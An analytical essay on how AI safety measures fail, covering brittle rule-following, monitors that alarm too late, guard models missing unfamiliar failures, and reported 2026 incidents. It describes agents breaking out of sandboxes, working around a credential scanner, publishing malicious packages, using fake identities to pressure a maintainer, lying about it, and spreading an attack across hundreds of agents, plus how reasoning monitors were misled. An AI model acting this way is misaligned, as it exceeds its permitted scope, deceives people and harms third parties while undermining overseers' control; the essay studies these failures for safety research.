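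This default is cautious only if caution is the best response the model can give without using the input. Suppose a classifier scores 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess scores $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on average, so abstaining is better. If one category makes up 90% of the examples, always naming it scores $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ on average, so the classifier will default to a confident answer. Kang and colleagues used this effect by setting the rewards so that their models would tend to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

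If chatbots behaved the same way, they would probably fail open, defaulting to helping because most of the requests in their training are harmless. But these experiments used much smaller models that predict labels or numbers, and the evidence on chatbots is mixed. Random padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more and Grok 4 Fast refuse less. This default also may not apply to jailbreaks, because they don't necessarily produce weak activity.

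OpenAI's safe-completions training offers a different kind of fallback. A model trained on plain refusals mainly has to judge whether a request is acceptable, and if it wrongly accepts one, little else may limit its answer. Safe-completions training also teaches the model to leave out dangerous detail while offering some help, and the model may keep doing this even when it misjudges the user's intentions.

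This account fits OpenAI's finding of slightly more frequent but less severe failures on openly malicious requests. Such a trade can be worthwhile, since a model that fails 20% more often still causes less expected harm if the mean severity of its failures drops by more than a sixth. But OpenAI tested fixed sets of prompts, so its results don't show whether a model would keep leaving out detail after a larger shift had stopped it recognising harmful requests. A patient attacker might also combine several partial answers into a complete one.

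### When the cautious action does the harm

A model can also do harm by keeping to a safety rule after circumstances have changed. Choi and Kwon (2026) call this brittle safety in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. In one of their scenarios, a process is writing heavily to the disk of a company's file server when a nightly archiving job normally runs. The cautious response is to log the activity and wait for the engineer on call. Then a monitor shows that the process has encrypted more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds. Waiting would now cause harm, so the agent should stop the process at once.

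To measure brittle safety, researchers took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing safety test and added to each a short update that changed which action was best. They calculated how often a model that had chosen the right action before the update still chose it afterwards. The average for 12 models was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on everyday questions altered in the same way. Every model kept its original choice more often on the safety questions, by between less than one percentage point for Qwen3-32B and 56 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

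Accuracy before the update did not reliably predict this rigidity. On dilemmas about scarce resources, all 12 models chose the right action more than 90% of the time before the update. Afterwards, Qwen3-32B still chose the old action in 13.7% of the cases it had got right, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 90%.

In most cases the models had understood the update. Choi and Kwon examined 121 written explanations of failures from 11 models. According to the abstract, the models acknowledged the update in every case, but in the detailed results Llama-3.1-8B did so only 59% of the time and otherwise often gave a bare refusal. In 76% of the explanations, the model ruled out a kind of action whatever the circumstances. The researchers consider brittle safety a form of goal misgeneralization, in which models have learned to follow a rule instead of preventing the harm it was meant to stop.

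In 67% of its explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead cited a suspicion that the update was false or manipulative. Choi and Kwon argue that this suspicion is excessive, since the model showed none on the everyday questions. But people have more reason to lie to an AI agent about a server than about a social occasion, so different levels of suspicion may be appropriate. An attacker could also have written the updates, which were plain text added to the prompt. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that their measure may count reasonable distrust as rigidity, and that training models to accept updates more readily could make them easier to manipulate.

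External safeguards can share this weakness. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios for software agents, including the one about the file server, in which inaction had become harmful. Three safeguards that were given only the agent's proposed action, such as "log and wait", flagged none of the 24 harmful delays. One of them, a language model applying a fixed company policy, also blocked 6 of the 24 correct interventions. A safeguard that was also given the current state of the system caught every harmful delay and blocked no correct action. The researchers acknowledge that this result is an upper bound on what such a safeguard could achieve, because theirs was given all the relevant facts.

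Brittle safety is hard to represent on a failure curve because a sentence or two of new information barely changes the prompt but reverses the right answer. The model fails because its behaviour doesn't change abruptly enough. A test that counted only forbidden actions would give the model a perfect score even while the server's files were being encrypted.

It also reveals a hidden assumption in Plaut's case for caution. In the model by Liaw and Plaut, abstaining is always worth 0, so a system should act only if acting is worth more than that. If waiting costs $w$, it should act whenever

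$$r(x) > -w.$$

When a robot arm is swinging towards a worker, $w$ is very large, and even a risky emergency stop may be better than asking for help. A lift can safely stop when its power fails because a stationary lift rarely hurts anyone. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying after a part fails.

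## Whether failure gives warning

A usable warning must leave someone time to prevent the harm, and false alarms must be rare enough that people still respond. Keeping false alarms rare is difficult when harm is also rare. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its operators receive about 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 for every real one. They may be able to run an automatic second check on each alarm, but they probably can't have a person investigate each one.

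### Early warning and late detection

A monitor can detect failures accurately but too late to give warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with a simple failure, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They set each monitor's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of healthy validation responses. Then, on new responses, they compared the time of the first alarm with the start of the repetition.

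One monitor raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit. Its AUROC was above 0.998 on all three models tested, so it separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. But it never gave advance warning, because by then the loop had already used up all the available length.

The researchers also trained probes to detect an approaching loop from a model's activations. For looping responses that triggered an alarm, the table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop.

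| Model | Probe | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes for Apertus and Llama seem to give real warning, though they may have partly been detecting response length, since loops in these models usually started after a healthy response would have ended. Operators most need warning under distribution shift, but on prompts from sources that the probes hadn't trained on, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. These probes still detected nearly every loop eventually.

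Monitors based on the model's confidence did worse. On Apertus, their first alarm typically came at least 400 tokens after the loop had started, because the model becomes unusually confident only once it is copying its own output. Loops are not safety failures, and De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. But their distinction applies there too, since a high AUROC for a safety monitor doesn't show that its alarms come in time.

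### A classifier that fails confidently

Safeguards can also fail without any obvious sign. Some systems check for harmful text with a small classifier that works from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, so unless the classifier is retrained, it receives embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

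Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained classifiers on embeddings from two Qwen models, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. They used AUROC to measure how well the classifiers separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

The classifier's ROC-AUC started at 85% to 90%. It fell by less than 5% when the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ below 0.01, but dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing, once $\sigma$ passed 0.02, so the failure was abrupt as noise increased. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. That share may be even higher, because the paper also gives confident errors as 38.4% of all test comments at an accuracy of 51.7%, which works out at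 about 80% of errors.

The way the classifier calculates confidence explains why it stayed high. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding $z$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $s = w \cdot z + b$. A positive score means toxic and a negative one harmless, and its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|s|}}.$$

A comment with a score of 2 counts as toxic with 88% confidence. If noise lowers the score by 4, to -2, the comment counts as harmless with the same confidence. Noise can therefore change the verdict without lowering confidence, so an operator who watches average confidence may notice little.

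### How much noise is 0.02?

Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, equivalent to turning it by about one degree. Their equations imply a much larger change. They scale every embedding to length 1 and then add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $d$ numbers. With $d = 896$, the total length of the noise is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60.$$

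Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about $\arctan(0.60) \approx 31$ degrees. If the embedding has 1,024 dimensions, the angle is about 33 degrees. The researchers also use 1,024 to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio.

On this reading, the classifiers are much less fragile than the headline suggests. Their ROC-AUC hardly changed under noise of 0.01, which rotates an embedding by about 17 degrees.

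The one-degree figure does fit another of the paper's tests, which added the same vector, of total length 0.02, to every embedding. But adding the same vector changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so toxic comments should still score higher than harmless ones. The paper reports that performance fell to near chance in this test too, at least at the largest shifts, and its equations don't explain why.

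Artificial noise is also an imperfect substitute for a model update. The noise shifts each comment's embedding independently, whereas an update passes every comment through the same new network, so similar comments will probably shift in similar ways. A classifier may withstand that better, but a replacement model could also organise its embeddings so differently that the old classifier becomes useless. The researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the size of real changes as an unknown. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can stay high while a classifier fails, but not how often updates cause such failures.

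They also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings than in the base model's, and they attribute this to alignment training. That conclusion is weak because model size could also explain the difference. The instruction-tuned model had 4 billion weights and the base model had 0.6 billion.

Developers can catch this kind of failure with little effort by keeping a set of labelled examples and testing the classifier on them after every update, as the researchers recommend. With 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments, an ROC-AUC near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a fall from 85% to that level would be unmistakable.

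### Testing monitors on failures they have never seen

Labelled examples help only with kinds of failure that people already know about. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors catch new kinds, using a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

Guard models are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing ones were trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure missing from their training data. Developers would also soon train the next generation on any new failures in a benchmark. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure, then tested the models on those seven.

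To compare monitors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar kinds of safe conversations. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. The main guard model, based on Gemma 2 9B, had a recall of 90.8% on unsafe conversations like those in its training set, but far lower recall on most of the unfamiliar failures.

They then added detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. This is the kind of signal that Plaut's case for caution requires. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $t$-th of $n$ tokens the probability $p_t$, the perplexity is

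$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a conversation unlike them should have a higher perplexity.

The second detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of typical safe conversations. If $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the safe training conversations, the distance is

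$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

It counts a deviation as large if safe conversations rarely vary in that direction. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation 5 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 5, but one 5 units from the average in the second has a distance of only 0.5.

The researchers multiplied the detector's score by a constant and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest constant that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and never used the unfamiliar failures to set it.

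### What the detectors caught and missed

The table gives recall for each of the seven failures.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests in code | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using a tool without telling the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
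| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming, with a hidden plan to cause harm | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering the user towards harmful choices | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The paper's main result is that adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, which the abstract gives as 39% and 45%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, a slightly larger gain but a lower final level. The combined monitor still missed more than 97% of cases in each of the two tool categories and in insecure code.

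Part of the reason is that perplexity averages over the whole conversation. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises only to about 5.3. If every token is mildly surprising, with a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Flattery affects the wording of a whole reply, while a lie about a failed tool may take only a few words.

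Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. The guard model's activations mostly reflect distinctions that mattered in its training, so a new failure may produce ordinary activations. The activations for flattering and controlling replies lay mostly along the same line that separated familiar safe and unsafe conversations, and the detector helped less with these replies than with jailbreaks.

A guard model with 1.5 billion weights and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, about the same as the 36.0% for one with 32 billion weights and no detector. Larger models didn't always do better. With both detectors, the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma did worse than the 9-billion-weight one, and the researchers suspect the larger model's training settings were the cause.

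Guard models were also trained on six of the unfamiliar failures and tested on the seventh. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, recall on scheming rose to 82%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%. More varied training data therefore helped the models detect some new failures, but not reliably.

### The cost of flagging the unfamiliar

A conversation can be unfamiliar and still be safe. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the guard models' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, and with perplexity added it flagged 10.9%. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4%, so it would have been useless to a Swahili speaker.

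When the researchers then added just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, false alarms fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This makes occasional retraining look practical, if someone can check which unfamiliar conversations are harmless. But 7.6% is still far above the 1% target, and each new language or product feature could increase false alarms again.

The guard model's perfect score in Swahili may be less impressive than it looks. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so a guard model that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same score.

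MOOD also tests detection rather than early warning, because its monitors score completed conversations. That may be soon enough for text, if the system holds back each reply until the monitor has checked it, but it can be too late for an agent that uses tools. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. Before answering, the assistant emails the user's conversation log and profile data to someone without saying so. A monitor that scores the finished conversation could flag this only after the email had been sent.

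### Signals before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signals that appear before an abrupt change, even when nobody knows where the threshold is. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the theory and the early evidence. A stable system, such as a fish population, returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. As the system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken and it recovers more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down.

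Slow recovery also changes how the system fluctuates from day to day. Let $y_n$ be its distance from the usual state at step $n$, $a$ the fraction of that distance that remains after one step, $\varepsilon_n$ a random disturbance with variance 1, and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances. Then

$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + \sigma\varepsilon_n, \qquad \text{variance of } y = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

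With $\sigma = 1$, the effect of slower recovery is:

| Fraction left after one step ($a$) | Fraction left after ten steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |

Disturbances that used to fade now accumulate, so the variance grows. Each state also becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). The review cites an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined, and a recording in which the variance of a patient's brain activity increased minutes before an epileptic seizure.

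### Collapses without a signal

These signals do not always appear before an abrupt change. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a rare shock can push a system into a different state even when the system is far from a tipping point, and that a fast, permanent change in conditions also gives no warning. Pasting a very long document into a chat would be a change of the second kind.

A system can approach a threshold gradually and still give no warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the most common signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models. A system with several variables may slow down in only one combination of them, and observers may be measuring something else. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) found that stable fluctuations in other directions can hide the growth in variance,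 and concluded that a lack of signals doesn't mean a transition is far away. According to *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a shift, instead of rising, if the forces holding the system in place get stronger over a narrower range.

Early-warning signals can also give false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. The signals can also precede a steep but reversible change, so they are little help in predicting whether a coming failure will be catastrophic.

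### Nobody has tested these signals on safety behaviour

No published study appears to test whether rising variance or slower recovery precedes a loss of safety in a language model. The nearest work concerns other kinds of change. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) measured how often proper nouns appeared at each position in a model's output. At intermediate temperatures, the frequency took longer to settle, which is a sign of critical slowing down. This effect emerged early in training.

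Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied small networks that memorise their training examples and much later suddenly learn the general rule. In earlier experiments on arithmetic, a measure of curvature in weight space began to rise 600 to 1,600 training steps before the networks generalised. This rise warns of a sudden gain in ability rather than a loss of safety, and it doesn't depend on variance or recovery.

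*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) is closer to the subject. It proposes a monitor that flags when a model's output is about to turn from good to bad, and reports correct predictions of the direction and rough timing of the change in three model families. However, the monitor compares the strength of competing content in the model's attention, so the paper doesn't test the signals from ecology either.

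Critical slowing down may not occur in these models. A model with fixed weights starts every new conversation in the same state, so it has nothing to recover from between conversations. Rising variance in pass/fail results would also add no information beyond the failure rate. If the failure rate is $p$, the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$, which increases from about 0.01 at a failure rate of 1% to 0.25 at 50%.

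Recovery makes more sense within a long conversation, where earlier messages influence later answers. Researchers could insert one manipulative message into conversations of different lengths and count how many turns the probability of refusal takes to return to its previous level. If recovery took more turns in longer conversations, and refusals collapsed at still greater lengths, slower recovery might serve as a warning. The related VISAGE score measures how much safety a model loses when its weights are disturbed, but not how quickly the model recovers.

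## Long agent runs and the incidents of 2026

In August 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken within a single conversation. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

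Even if this decline is gradual, the possible harm is extreme and irreversible. OpenAI's statement gives no failure rate or number of messages, so it doesn't show whether the answers get worse gradually or suddenly. Long conversations also differ from the earlier experiments, where most of the padding was unrelated to the request. They contain the user's attempts at persuasion and the model's own replies, and one concession may make the next more likely. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up through subtle or changing cues.

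### An agent that keeps trying

Agents can work for far longer than most conversations last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured.

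In one case, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results.

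Those earlier models would have scored perfectly on a test of staying in the sandbox, but as much from lack of persistence as from respect for limits. The new model would also have scored perfectly if the test had lasted only half an hour.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by another company's AI model. The harm was slight, but the case does not meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition for an exact restoration, because outsiders had acted on the change.

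In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and it worked around a scanner that had blocked it from using a login credential. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so safeguards that checked one action at a time missed the pattern. But the model had written, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was evading the scanner, so anyone who read the whole run would have had a clear warning.

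OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it could run, so its low severity may have been partly luck.

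The episode was a fairly graceful failure, mainly because OpenAI had given few users access to the model, monitored it closely and kept a way to switch it off. Testing before deployment had not been enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar sequence at Anthropic. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed. Some of the runs that went wrong in 2026 lasted about 34 hours, too long to observe from start to finish in a 24-hour review.

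### Drift and exposure

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting is one cause of goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. But OpenAI published no figures on how the failure rate varied with run length.

Even a constant hourly risk produces more failures in longer runs, so a higher failure rate in those runs isn't by itself evidence of drift. Under drift, the hourly failure rate would rise among runs that have been safe so far. If the risk is constant and 2% of runs fail in the first hour, about 2% of the remaining runs will fail in the thirtieth. With drift, that share might be 10%. Reminding the agent of its instructions could help against drift caused by forgetting, but not against a constant risk unrelated to memory.

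The hourly failure rate can even fall as runs get longer. If a few runs are much more dangerous than the rest, perhaps because their task has no legitimate solution, they tend to fail early, and the runs that remain are safer on average. This could hide drift in the remaining runs.

Hours are also a poor scale for comparing models. In a later hacking test (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network, while its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. Ten hours into the task, the newer model would typically have been much closer to finishing.

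### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. The agents had to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

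| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with such actions | Runs expected if actions fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actions clustered in a few runs. If all 19 had fallen independently and at random over the 122 runs, the expected number of runs with at least one would have been

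$$122\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{121}{122}\right)^{19}\right] \approx 18.$$

The actions occurred in only ten runs. Part of the gap arises because the estimate pools models that behaved differently, but distributing each model's actions at random over its own runs still gives about 16. For Mythos 5 alone, the chance that 17 randomly placed actions would fall in nine runs or fewer is less than one in a thousand.

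The actions clustered because, according to AISI, most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which used fake identities and messages to maintainers to try to get the same code approved. The count of 19 depends on how that effort is divided into actions, so the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action is a better measure.

But the runs weren't independent either. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In an August post on evaluations by outside testers, OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, so one model's failure made another's easier. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge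 within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Mythos 5's failure rate of 9 in 43, or 21%, therefore describes four days under particular conditions and doesn't predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. The zeros for the other five models are also weak evidence, because those models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that fails in 20% of runs would complete nine without a failure 13% of the time.

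The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided open internet access and disabled the classifiers. These conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only one of 35.

Warnings came both before and during the incident. On 21 July, four days before it began, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it later admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough. During the most serious run, a member of the public warned publicly that the proposed code was malicious, but the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. AISI first learned of the problem on 28 July, when its security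 monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Once this warning reached someone who could act on it, AISI stopped every run within about an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had already been going on for up to three days.

### Replaying the decisions

Researchers can study an incident they can't rerun on the real internet by restarting the model from a point in the record and seeing what it does next. In September 2026, Anthropic published such an analysis of incidents in its own hacking tests, where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

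In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

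AISI ran a similar experiment on the incident from its own tests. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, and the model could agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out.

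Of all the incidents, these edits come closest to a graded condition. Anthropic's result looks like a threshold, while AISI's shows no effect, perhaps because the situations differed or AISI's edits were less conclusive. Even a clear threshold would not give a transition width, because strength of evidence, like distance between languages, has no measured scale.

Replays also produce much higher failure rates than complete runs, because they start from a situation that most runs may never reach. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes how Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If one complete run in 20 reached that point, an 83% attack rate there would add only about four percentage points to the failure rate of complete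 runs.

A single incident can also make a model look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into outside accounts and stopped as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, which looks like a graceful failure. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed. The two models responded to different kinds of evidence, so a test that varies only one kind could reveal one model's limits and miss the other's.

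The incidents also raise doubts about whether a model's written reasoning gives reliable warning. In July, Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's statements that it believed it was in a simulation, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue the task. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Reasoning can still be informative, since the OpenAI model that evaded a scanner had written about it openly. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all these cases.

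### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI next studied attacks of this kind in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

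As with the padded tasks, these rates depend on ability as well as willingness. If two equally willing models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeded in 15% of its attempts and the other in 75%, they would complete attacks in 6% and 30% of runs, close to AISI's figures for Sol and Astra. But ability probably does not explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

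OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In the system card it published with Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, which show Sol going beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But a developer who relied on Astra's 0% would not have known that its failure rate could approach 30% in a different simulation.

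Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. AISI cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

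### Failures that spread between agents

The largest incident of that summer was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. According to Help Net Security, Hugging Face disclosed in July that autonomous AI agents had broken in, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking evaluations.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described how the behaviour spread. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Tests of single agents can't reproduce these conditions,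 in which each agent could read messages from hundreds of others.

Contact between agents can produce a threshold even if each agent's own behaviour changes only gradually. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each infected individual infects $R$ others on average while nearly everyone is still uninfected. If $R$ is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one individual reaches about ten on average and dies out. If $R$ is above 1, an outbreak may take off, and the share of the population $z$ that it eventually reaches satisfies

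$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}.$$

For $R = 1.5$, this gives $z = 58\%$, or about 700 out of 1,200. This matches the Hugging Face figure, but many other processes could have produced the same number, so the match is no evidence that the agents followed this model. The model still shows how a slight increase in agents' willingness to copy one another could turn isolated failures into a mass failure.

The 700 agents belong to a single outbreak, so they don't count as 700 independent failures. If OpenAI had run the same evaluation again, the outbreak might have stopped after three agents or spread to nearly all of them.

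OpenAI was not warned in time. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had made the break-in public on 16 July. Also on 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, saying it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That statement may well have been accurate, but it covered one model's internal use, not the hacking evaluation, and did not show what OpenAI's agents were doing elsewhere.

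### Seven runs out of how many?

The incidents show that capable agents can take serious, unauthorised actions without anyone asking them to. They don't show how often this happens, because that also depends on how many comparable runs stayed safe. Anthropic identified four incidents involving seven runs, including one that its first search had missed. It searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found nothing else as serious. Those transcripts included non-hacking tests and training runs, so any rate calculated from these figures depends heavily on which runs are counted as comparable.

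| Runs used for comparison | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 481 million transcripts searched | 1 in 69 million |
| The 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The 141,000 hacking tests in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated versions of Mythos 5's incident | About 80% for Mythos 5 |

The first three rates are so low partly because the agents in most of those runs probably never faced the same temptation. The incidents should be compared with runs in which an agent was stuck on its task and could reach real systems but stayed within its scope. Nobody has published how many such runs there were. Even that number would give only one point on a failure curve, because conditions didn't vary in measured steps across the incidents.

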